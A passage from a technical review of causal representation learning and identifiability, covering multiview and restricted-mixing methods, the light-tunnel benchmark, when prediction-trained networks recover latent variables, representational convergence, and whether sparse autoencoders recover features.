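They also show that independent support, the main condition in Wang and Jordan's mistaken theorem, identifies the causes up to order, shift and scale if the mixing function is polynomial. The polynomial assumption rules out the rotation that refuted the original theorem, because no polynomial can move the points inside a circle and leave those outside in place.

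### Several views of the same case

The shop could ask each customer for a second response, such as a mark on a continuous scale of satisfaction. If the mark depends only on s and the text depends on both s and t, the two records have only s in common. A multiview method trains one encoder on the marks and another on the texts, rewarding codes that match and keep as much information as possible. The shared part of the code should therefore contain only s.

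Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, describe the guarantee for a recent method of this kind by Dingling Yao and colleagues. If each view is a smooth, invertible function of the causes that affect it, the method recovers the shared causes as a block. The causes may have almost any smooth distribution and may depend on one another. If the second record were a phone call that also depended on s and t, the shared block would contain both, and the method could not separate them. A rating out of five stars would break the invertibility assumption, because many different moods lead to four stars.

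A pair of views can also show one case before and after a change. Ahuja and colleagues list an earlier result for such pairs, by Johann Brehmer and others, which reaches element-wise identifiability for any smooth invertible mixing function. But the pair has to be counterfactual, meaning that every chance influence stays the same and only the intervention and its effects differ. A simulator can produce such pairs. Two reviews by the same customer, before and after receiving a voucher, don't meet this requirement, because they were written on different days and perhaps about different parcels.

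### Restrictions on the mixing function

The remaining route assumes that the causes affect the observations in separate ways, and it needs no labels, experiments or second records. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) studies several versions of this assumption. In the strictest, each factor controls its own set of observed numbers, as when every object in a picture affects different pixels. If the learned coordinates must also act on separate pixels, none of them can mix two objects, because it would change the pixels of both and so overlap with another coordinate. The paper proves that each factor can be recovered as a block, even if the factors are statistically dependent, provided that no factor splits further into parts that affect separate pixels.

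A shadow is enough to violate the assumption, because one object then darkens pixels that belong to another. Reflections, transparency and partial occlusion also violate it. A looser version lets the sets of pixels overlap as long as neither contains the other. It fails when an object is visible only in a mirror, since everything the object affects then lies within the mirror's pixels. A third version requires that any mixing of the factors make their effects less sparse. For one-dimensional factors, this holds whenever each one shares less than half of its pixels with the others, but it is hard to enforce in training. Matthes and colleagues tried a substitute penalty on synthetic data. It worked for small overlaps, but training settled on bad solutions more often as the overlap grew. These assumptions look unpromising for the reviews, where mood and subject both affect nearly every word.

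*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* requires small changes in any two causes to move the observation in perpendicular directions, instead of requiring the causes to affect separate pixels. The earlier measurements of harshness and technical language fail this test. One unit of s moves the pair (x₁, x₂) by (3, 1), and one unit of t moves it by (1, 2). The dot product of these directions is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, but it would be 0 if they were perpendicular.

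Right angles alone don't identify the causes. An identity mixing function meets the condition trivially, so the observed numbers themselves count as causes whatever their distribution. The paper illustrates the problem with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects. To choose between them, the paper requires that every combination of values be possible, so which variables count as the true ones depends on the shape of the field. A rectangular field favours Cartesian coordinates, because the largest distances from the centre are possible only at angles towards the corners. On a round field, Cartesian coordinates fail because the ball cannot be at the far end of both axes at once.

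Under these two conditions and some technical ones, the paper proves element-wise identifiability even when the causes are dependent. This is consistent with Matthes and colleagues' finding that right angles, without further assumptions about the latent distribution, can identify the causes at best up to a linear mixture. Here, the further assumption is that all combinations are possible.

The experiments covered 720 models trained on synthetic data with three, six or nine latent variables. Unconstrained models matched the data well but did not recover the variables. Adding a penalty for effects that are not perpendicular improved recovery greatly, often to nearly perfect scores, and dependence among the causes made little difference. But every data set came from a mixing function that obeyed the assumption. A further experiment supports the earlier explanation of why β-VAEs sometimes succeed.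 Letting the encoder use clouds of any shape, instead of ones aligned with the axes, lowered the average disentanglement score on images of coloured solids from 0.53 to 0.18, though the standard model's scores varied widely between seeds.

Restricting the causes themselves can also help. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) treats each cause as a binary variable, such as whether a student has mastered a skill, and assumes that each cause affects only some of the measurements. Observational data then determine the causes up to relabelling, except at a negligible set of parameter values. No unknown scale remains, because binary variables have none. The result covers measurements that are counts or yes-or-no answers, for which the proof for the identifiable VAE failed. But it requires the measurements to be independent of one another once the causes are known,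 which is more plausible for exam questions than for neighbouring words in a sentence.

### Which assumptions data can check

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* that most conditions in this literature are "not directly testable". Data and records can still rule some out.

| Evidence | What one can check | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | whether observations change between conditions, and whether the fitted latent variables are independent in each | the true causes are independent in each condition, and the mixing function never changes |
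| Interventions | which observations followed an intervention | the intervention fixed exactly one cause, and the mixing function is polynomial |
| Several views | whether the records belong to the same case | each record determines all the causes that affect it |
| Restricted mixing | whether a restricted model fits, and whether its coordinates occur in every combination | the real mixing function obeys the restriction |

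Passing a check is weak evidence. In the example where only the means changed, a and b are independent in every week, so they pass the same test as s and t. Researchers can sometimes design an experiment to meet a condition instead of testing for it afterward. Experimenters who set the causes themselves know which one changed, and Zheng and colleagues point out that adding measurements can make one of their conditions hold, that different causes affect different sets of measurements.

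According to *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025), some existing identifiability results break down under arbitrarily small departures from their assumptions, so assumptions that are nearly true can still give answers that are far from right. A proof therefore gives little idea of how a method will behave on real data, and researchers have to test the method on a system whose true causes are known.

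### The light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge ran such a trial on a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, sit between them on rotating frames. The experimenter controls five inputs, which serve as the true latent variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The observations are the camera's images and the readings of several sensors.

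Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so they pass the most light when aligned and very little when perpendicular. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees therefore produce the same dimming as angles of 50 and 80, but reflections from the frames form a halo in the image that reveals each angle separately. To confirm that the images contain all five inputs, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images. It predicted the inputs on 500 new images with an R² of 0.976, so missing information would not explain an unsupervised method's failure here.

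For comparison, the researchers built a noise-free simulated copy of the tunnel, which computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and the images with a small neural network. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add errors, and the polariser angles change how strong the flicker is relative to those errors. The noise therefore depends on the causes, which most of the theorems exclude. Zheng and colleagues allow this kind of noise, but they need three groups of measurements that are independent of one another given the causes.

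The first method, by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, learns by contrasting the data sets that interventions produce. It assumes that the causes influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise, that the mixing function is deterministic, and that there is an intervention on every cause. Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from a model of exactly this type. They collected 10,000 images without intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each shifting the mean of one input.

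They scored the result with the MCC, which is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true variables under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. Suppose the first coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.9 with s and 0.3 with t, and the second has 0.4 with s and 0.7 with t. Pairing the first with s and the second with t gives an average of 0.8, while the opposite pairing gives 0.35, so the MCC is 0.8.

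Over five seeds, the method's average MCC was 0.891 on the simulated copy and 0.285 on the real tunnel. The inputs in this experiment depended on one another, which may have inflated both scores in the way that Joshi and colleagues describe, so the true recovery on the real tunnel may be even worse. The method also tries to recover the arrows between the causes. It made 2.0 errors on the copy and 7.6 on the real data, with a reversed arrow counted as two errors, and each seed gave a very different graph on the real data. The two data sets differ mainly in their noise, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise, possibly because it has to detect interventions in the latent space, a delicate statistical task.

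The test of the multiview method divided the observations into four views. The images depend on all five inputs. The second view, made up of the lamp's electric current and four light readings, depends only on the three colours. The other two views are angle sensors, each of which depends on one polariser. The method was also given the correct list of which coordinates the views should share. It consistently recovered the three colours as a block from the images and the second view, even though different colour settings can produce similar light readings, which means that view is not fully invertible. It failed to recover the angle from the images and an angle sensor, though this should have been the easier task because the sensor's reading is almost an exact copy of the angle.

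The encoders for the angle sensors learned their part correctly, but the image encoder did not learn the angles. Its architecture does not explain the failure, because the same network predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels. Noise does not explain it either, because the results on the simulated copy were similar. After seeing the results, Gamella and colleagues guessed that the colours are easy to find because an image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, whereas the angles appear only in subtler patterns.

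CITRIS, the third method, learns from sequences. The inputs evolved over 100,000 steps, 80,000 of which were used for training. At each step the experimenters either left the inputs alone or set one of them to a random value, and they gave CITRIS a record of which one. CITRIS assigns a group of learned coordinates to each cause. Ideally, each group predicts its own cause with an R² near 1 and the others with an R² near 0. On the real data, the average R² for the matching cause was 0.092, and the highest for a wrong cause was 0.620. On the simulated copy, the figures were 0.120 and 0.636, so even without noise CITRIS neither separated the causes nor matched its groups to the right ones.

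Gamella and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, so the causal relations among the latent variables were artificial, and the test bears only on assumptions about the mixing function. They regard only failure as informative, because a method that passed could still fail on a more complicated system. They picked one method from each of three families, partly according to whose code they could obtain. For the contrastive method, the gap between real and simulated data suggests that an assumption about the mixing function is false. For the other two, they cannot tell whether the cause was false assumptions or failed training, and they do not rule out that a different architecture or more data would help. They first reproduced results from the original papers and tried a wide range of training settings, so a simple bug is unlikely.

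The CITRIS result and the failure to find the angles seem more worrying for interpretability than the problem with noise. A theorist can try to prove a theorem that allows for noise. But an identifiability theorem describes the solution that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it doesn't establish whether an actual run will reach it.

### Later tests and other real systems

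No published method yet seems to recover all five inputs from the tunnel's images without labels. Two later systems have used the tunnel's data with some success, but for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) infers which measured variables cause which, and performs strongly. *CIDER-FM* (2026) estimates how the red light affects one of the light sensors while the polariser angles remain hidden. Both start from named quantities such as lamp settings and sensor readings, so neither has to find the variables in the pixels.

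*CausalVerse* (2025) provides simulated images and videos from several domains, with 3 to 129 latent variables, compared with 3 to 5 for the tunnel. Li and colleagues used it to test causal constraints combined with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or filling in a hidden part. They found that how well a constraint works depends strongly on the task, and identifiability theory has offered little guidance on which task to choose.

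Researchers also report successes on real data where nobody knows the true latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the identifiable VAE to brain scans and inferred connections between regions around the hippocampus. Two of the connections were anatomically impossible as direct links, but both could be indirect effects. Zheng and colleagues estimated economic growth from internet searches and the brightness of cities at night, and argue that their estimates are more informative than the official figures. In data from educational tests, Zhang and colleagues found latent skills that closely match concepts from the field. These results are encouraging, but agreement with anatomy, economic judgement and educational theory is a looser standard than the one used with the light tunnel, because a blend of two skills could also look sensible to a teacher.

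## What networks trained by prediction recover

Unlike the methods used in the light tunnel, which were designed to recover latent variables, language models and image classifiers are trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) or the correct label. One theory nevertheless describes what such networks must learn. In this theory, the labels play the same role as the strike and the product launch in the shop example. The theory says that if many labels depend on the causes, each in its own way, a network that predicts them all has little freedom in how it stores the causes.

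### Why two perfect predictors must agree

Many networks end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a last representation f(x) and keeps a vector g(y) for every possible label y. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the totals into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum over all labels y′.

This form covers ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are tokens. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result with a short proof: if two models of this form give the same probabilities, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

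1. Choose a reference label y₀ and subtract its log-probability from that of another label. The denominator cancels:

   log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

2. A second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input and label, so

   f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

3. Suppose both representations contain M numbers. Choose M labels besides y₀, and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for the second model to get L′. The M equations then become

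   Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

4. If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every input. If the vectors f(x) also spread out in all M directions, A must be invertible too.

The requirements in the last step make up the diversity condition, which says that neither the representations nor the label differences may lie in a smaller subspace. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has enough labels because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in its representation. The refund network has too few because it predicts only "refund" or "no refund". Its single label difference can determine u = s + t but nothing else.

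Now suppose the shop predicts three outcomes: refund, replacement and no action. Let the log-odds relative to no action be s + t for a refund and 2t for a replacement. One network could store (s, t) and another (s + t, s − t), and both could make the same predictions by using different label vectors. But no network of this form could store (s³, t), because no weighted sum of s³ and t with fixed weights equals s + t.

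The result applies only to the last representation before the output. Interpretability researchers often study middle layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability in those layers as an open problem.

### From agreement to the world

The derivation relates two models to each other, but does not yet relate either one to the customers. The example made that connection by assuming that the log-odds were weighted sums of s and t. If the log-odds were st and 2t instead, any two perfect predictors would still agree, but on linear mixtures of st and t, and no weighted sum of those gives s.

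To extend the argument from agreement between two models to recovery of the true latent variables, theorists treat the real process that produces the labels as the second model. They assume that the true latent variables produce the labels through the same formula that the network uses. A network that predicts perfectly must then match the true variables up to a linear map, by the same four steps.

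In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) state when a network that predicts several numerical quantities at once recovers the latent variables. The shop might predict the cost of compensation and the number of days until the customer's next order. If each quantity is a weighted sum of s and t plus Gaussian noise, and the two sets of weights are not proportional, the best-fitting network recovers s and t up to a linear mixture. In general, there must be at least as many tasks with independent weights as there are latent variables. Chen and colleagues remove the remaining mixture by modelling how each latent variable changes between tasks from a cause of the target to an effect of it.

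*Complete or Sparse*, by Junze Zhou and David Klindt, treats classification. The true log-odds of the labels are again weighted sums of the latent variables, and the number of independent directions among these weights is the effective dimension. It is 1 for the refund problem, although there are two causes, and 2 for the problem with three outcomes. If the representation has at least as many numbers as the effective dimension, every encoder that minimises the prediction loss has the form

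h(z) = Az + ν(z).

The part Az is linear in the true variables and determines the predictions. The part ν(z) lies in directions that don't affect the output and can be any function.

This guarantee is limited because the matrix A preserves only the combinations of causes that affect the labels. It recovers all the latent variables, up to a linear mixture, only when the effective dimension equals the number of latent variables. Someone who examines every direction in a layer may also find nonlinear components in ν that don't affect the output.

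When the representation has too few numbers, the best encoder is nonlinear except for some unusual arrangements of the labels. Suppose the labels depend on both s and t, but the network stores only one number. If the best encoder were linear, say s + t, every review with t = −s would get the code 0 and the same prediction, even though the true label probabilities vary among these reviews. Since the encoder is optimal, no small change to the code of any of these reviews could reduce the loss. Zhou and Klindt show that this is possible only if all the label vectors are identical. The network would then make the same prediction for every review, and even a crude linear encoder does better than that, so s + t can't be the best encoder.

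They checked the threshold on synthetic data with an effective dimension of 8, comparing linear encoders with small neural networks whose representations had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 numbers. Below 8, the neural networks predicted better for all three distributions of latent variables. At 8 and 10, both predicted almost perfectly.

It is hard to know whether a real language model is above or below the threshold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the effective dimension could be as high as 49,999 if text has that many latent variables, while a representation has at most thousands of numbers. If the effective dimension were that high, the theorem about too few dimensions would apply instead of the linear guarantee.

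### Concepts behind the next token

These theorems assume that an input fully determines its latent variables, but much text leaves mood or intention ambiguous. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It models concepts as discrete variables that generate both a context x and the next token y, and it allows any dependence among the concepts. Given the concepts, x and y are independent, so earlier words can influence the next one only through the concepts.

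Under several conditions, a model trained to predict the next token has representations of approximately this form:

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for every combination c of concept values. If the concepts are whether the customer is unhappy and whether the review is about the product, the list has four entries, each the logarithm of a combination's probability given the text. On this account, the representation encodes what a reader could infer from the text about the customer's mood, which may not match the actual mood.

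The formula would explain why the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen". Switching from one word to the other in either pair changes the probabilities of the same concept and leaves the others unchanged, so A maps both changes to nearly the same vector. It would also explain why linear probes and steering vectors often work.

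But A need not be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and no matrix can compress a million numbers into a few thousand without losing information. So the result is weaker than linear identifiability unless there are few concepts or their probabilities have a simple structure.

The conditions are also demanding. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts, but the probabilities of the concepts given a token alone must be nearly the same for all the tokens used in the proof. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because many tokens can express the same concept. However, A is built from these differences between tokens, so shrinking them seems to reduce the signal as well as the error.

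In simulations with binary concepts, linear classifiers became more accurate as the number of observed variables grew, which the theory predicts. For real language models, Liu and colleagues used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one concept. They compared the direction between the two members of each pair with the weights of a classifier trained to tell them apart. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each direction matched its own classifier much better than it matched the other classifiers. This is fairly weak support for the theory, because the directions and the classifiers came from the same representations. A classifier that separates two groups will usually point roughly from one to the other, whatever process generated the text.

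### Neurons that track single variables

An interpreter still can't tell from a linear mixture which number stands for sentiment. One way to undo the mixing is to exploit sparsity, as sparse autoencoders are meant to do. *Complete or Sparse* also gives conditions under which training makes each neuron encode one latent variable, so no unmixing is needed.

In this setting the label comes first, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. The latent variables are never negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, with most values small and a few large. The network has as many neurons as there are latent variables, and its activations cannot be negative either. Training selects the encoder with the smallest average squared activation, or energy, among those that predict perfectly and have a fixed amount of variance within classes.

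To see why this separates the variables, suppose s and t both have mean 1 within a class. A neuron that computes s has variance 1 and energy 2. A neuron that computes (s + t)/√2 also has variance 1, but its energy is 3 because the two positive means add up. Mixing positive variables therefore raises the energy without raising the variance. Negative weights could cancel the means, but they would produce negative activations. The energy is lowest when each neuron computes one variable, up to order and a positive scale.

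The researchers trained networks on data with five latent variables and 100 classes. Every configuration recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. In the main comparison, only networks with non-negative outputs that were trained on the sparse non-negative data separated the variables from one another. This separation was slow. After a million updates, only three of ten runs had reached an MCC of 0.90, but all ten did with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

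Zhou and Klindt then violated the assumptions one at a time. With weight decay, moderate dependence between the latent variables did little harm, and networks whose outputs could be negative still reached an MCC of 0.968. Flipping the signs of the latent variables did far more harm, lowering the MCC to 0.770 when the flip probability was 0.1 and to 0.049 when it was 0.5. This limits the result considerably, because many quantities, such as sentiment, can be positive or negative.

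Nobody knows the true latent variables of real systems, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If some neurons in two systems have each captured a latent variable, then more selective neurons in one system should be more likely to have a match in the other. They scored selectivity automatically and measured each neuron's match by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other system.

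| Systems | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four image classifiers and vision models | 12 directed pairs, on ImageNet images | more selective neurons had better matches in every pair |
| GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama | 100,000 frequent single words | same pattern, but weaker |
| Visual cortex of two macaques | 58 and 110 neurons, on 3,200 images | correlations of 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.312) |

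The macaque correlations are not statistically significant, so they add little evidence. The results for artificial networks are stronger, but they have other explanations. For example, a neuron that responds to one common texture would be both selective and easy to match, whether or not that texture corresponds to a latent variable in the theorem.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

All these guarantees require perfect predictions, which no trained network makes. Nielsen and colleagues prove that recovery can be far from linear even when predictions are nearly perfect as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that ordinary training reduces. The KL divergence averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighting each label by its probability under the first model, so labels to which that model gives very low probability barely affect it.

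The construction permutes the labels. Suppose a network sends reviews to four departments. It represents each review as one of four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, one per department. Each department's label vector points in the same direction as its point and has length ρ. In one network, the order around the circle is delivery, defects, price, praise. In another, defects and price are swapped.

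With ρ = 10, both networks give the correct department a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But for a review about delivery, the first network makes defects 22,000 times as likely as price, and the second reverses this ratio. No linear map relates the two representations, because delivery and price are at opposite points in the first, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are adjacent in the second. As ρ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero while the representations do not change.

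Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models. When they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations, stayed at about 0.001. If each input has only one label, both models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss. A low training loss alone is therefore not evidence that a network has found the true variables up to a linear map.

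The derivation fails at its first step, which subtracts log-probabilities. The proof requires these differences to be right for every label, including clearly wrong ones, but the training loss barely changes whether the model gives a clearly wrong label a probability of one in a million or one in a billion.

Something similar but less dramatic happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with a two-dimensional final representation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The experiment shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem's case of nearly identical predictions,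 because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, far from zero. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes.

A different distance restores the guarantee. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and across labels after putting them on a common scale, so unlikely labels count fully. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 0 means they are equivalent. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

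Wider networks came closer to meeting the condition. On a synthetic task with two-dimensional inputs, the researchers compared hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, with up to twenty seeds at each width. As width increased, both the average distance and its variation between seeds fell, and the representations became more similar. This may partly explain why large models often seem to learn similar representations, but the task was tiny, and the theory does not explain the effect.

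A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), obtains a similar guarantee from a simpler quantity, the average squared difference between the models' logits, which are the values f(x)·g(y) before they are converted into probabilities. KL divergence also bounds this quantity if every label always has probability at least τ, but the bound is 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

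The same paper tests the consequences in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On a synthetic task, students trained with KL divergence were as accurate as the teacher (99.9%), but their mean canonical correlation with it was only 0.58. Students trained to match the logits reached a correlation of 0.999. On images of birds, linear classifiers could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher, but did barely better than chance on the students trained with KL divergence. Matching the logits preserved most of this information. Labels for the directions in a large model therefore may not apply to a smaller model distilled from it, even if both models give the same answers.

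### Convergence between models

Some researchers expect convergence for broader reasons than these theorems. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent data more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that when a vision model places two photographs near each other, a language model tends to do the same with their captions, and this agreement increases as the models get stronger.

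In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that model size alone can raise such scores. Wide representations can look similar by chance, and deep models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which images were paired with which texts, then corrected the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the distances at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but find little evidence that models converge on the distances between inputs.

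Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because it is applied to the best match over all layers and the chance level of that maximum depends on the model. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either at mid depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They regard convergence on the distances as an open question.

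The outcome of this dispute matters less than it might seem for recovering separate variables. Suppose one model stores (s, t) and another stores the rotated pair (a, b). Rotation preserves the distance between any two reviews, so the models agree on all distances and neighbours even though none of their coordinates match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis without first specifying what they are comparing and which differences they count as harmless.

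Models may also agree for reasons other than that they capture reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that shared architecture accounts for much of the resemblance, although Gröger and colleagues would distrust such raw scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes the more modest reading that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For example, if all the available reviews came from shops where only unhappy customers write about the product, every model could learn the same mixture of mood and topic.

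### Robust agents

The other argument concerns behaviour. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises the result. For example, software that decides how to compensate the shop's customers might need to keep making nearly the best decisions after voucher campaigns, strikes and product launches. If it treated topic as an effect of mood, it would expect vouchers to change what people write about, and would eventually choose badly. Its choices under enough different changes therefore reveal which variable affects which.

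The range of changes is essential. *General agents contain world models* considers agents that can achieve many goals in a single environment. Such agents must be able to predict the results of their actions, but they need not know the causal relation between two variables that change at the same moment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a deterministic agent that can achieve every goal up to a planning depth n, and random choices make the recovery less accurate.

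Richens and Everitt's theorem takes the causal variables as given, which limits its use for interpretability. The proof starts with a list of variables, such as topic, sentiment and compensation, and recovers the relations among them from the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that an agent that sees only text would divide the world into those variables, or that any direction in its activations would correspond to one of them.

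## Whether sparse autoencoders find the individual features

Even under favourable conditions, training by prediction gives an interpreter only a linear mixture of the latent variables. A language model probably also represents far more variables than any of its layers has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the mixing with the extra assumption that only a few variables are active in any given text. For example, a customer could complain in a review about lateness, damage, rudeness, a missing manual or many other things, but few reviews contain more than two or three complaints.

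### How sparsity undoes a mixture

Suppose a network stores the blends a and b, and in most reviews either s or t is zero. A review with s = 1 and t = 0 has a = 0.71 and b = 0.71, so describing it takes two non-zero numbers in the blended coordinates but only one in the original coordinates. The same is true of every review with a single active cause. An interpreter who looks for the coordinates with the fewest non-zero values will therefore find s and t, up to order and scale.

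Sparsity can even help in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has numbers. Suppose a layer with two numbers stores three complaints, about lateness, damage and rudeness, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each complaint has its own direction, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0)

a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is v = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃. For now, the interpreter knows the directions and wants the three strengths.

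A review that complains only about lateness, with strength 2, gives v = (2, 0). Neither of the other two directions is parallel to v, so an interpreter who knows that only one complaint is active can conclude that it is lateness with strength 2.

A review that complains about lateness and damage, each with strength 1, gives v = a₁ + a₂ = (0.5, 0.87). But the three directions add up to zero, so a₁ + a₂ = −a₃. The same activation could come from rudeness with strength −1, and a search for the fewest active features would pick this wrong answer.

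Requiring non-negative strengths removes the ambiguity. Every set of strengths that produces this activation is (1, 1, 0) with the same amount added to all three. Adding a positive amount makes all three complaints active, and adding a negative amount makes rudeness negative. So (1, 1, 0) is the only non-negative answer with at most two active complaints. Three equally strong complaints would still cancel out, giving the same activation as a review with no complaints, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the same arrangement.

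The general condition uses the spark of a set of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If at most k features are active and the spark is greater than 2k, the activation determines the strengths uniquely, even when they may be negative. To see why, suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most k non-zero values, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values and would give an activation of zero, so 2k or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being greater than 2k. The directions for the three complaints have a spark of 3, which is enough for one active feature (3 > 2) but not for two (3 < 4).

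Even a unique answer may be hard to find, because searching for the sparsest one is computationally intractable in general. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite a standard result for the case where the directions are known. If there are N features and K are active at once, recovery succeeds with high probability when the layer has more than about K log(N/K) numbers. For a million features with 50 active, that is about 500 numbers, up to a constant factor, and many language models have layers several times as wide.

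*Complete or Sparse* connects the spark condition to trained classifiers. The linear guarantee recovers only Az, the combinations of latent variables that affect the labels. Suppose that at most k latent variables are active, and that the labels depend on them only through a smaller set of measurements, A\*z. If the spark of A\* is greater than 2k and the classifier predicts perfectly, A and A\* map the same vectors to zero, so A's spark is also greater than 2k. Az then determines all the latent variables, because only one z with at most k active variables can produce it.

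However, the theorem shows only that z can be recovered when A is known, and an interpreter normally has only the activations. In the accompanying simulations, sparse inference with supervision recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which also has to find the directions, reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one variable was active per input, and did notably worse as more became active.

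### When the directions are unknown

Suppose that every review makes two of the three complaints, in varying proportions, so that the activations fill the plane. If all three directions are turned by 20 degrees, the new directions divide the plane into three wedges, and every activation in a wedge is a non-negative sum of the two directions at its edges. The turned dictionary therefore reconstructs every review perfectly with two active features, just as the true one does. Requiring non-negative strengths doesn't determine the directions, even though it determined the strengths when the directions were known. Reviews with a single complaint would help, because they lie along the true directions, and the turned dictionary would need two features for each instead of one.

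The combinations must also vary. If lateness and rudeness always occurred together in equal amounts, one feature for the pair would describe the data with fewer active features than the two true ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns such requirements into a theorem about two SAEs trained on the same data. The theorem requires both SAEs to reconstruct almost every activation accurately. It also requires that every feature appear in more than one combination, that no two features always appear together, and that the strengths vary enough within each combination.

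The theorem also has a geometric condition on the features that are active in either of two inputs. Whatever strengths these features have, the squared length of the resulting activation must differ from the sum of the squared strengths by at most a fraction δ of that sum. If every review contains a single complaint, two reviews involve at most two directions. Strengths of 1 and 1 then have a sum of squares of 2 but give a squared length of 1, while strengths of 1 and −1 give 3, so δ is 0.5. If a review may contain two complaints, two reviews can involve all three directions, and equal strengths cancel to zero, so δ is 1 and the condition rules nothing out.

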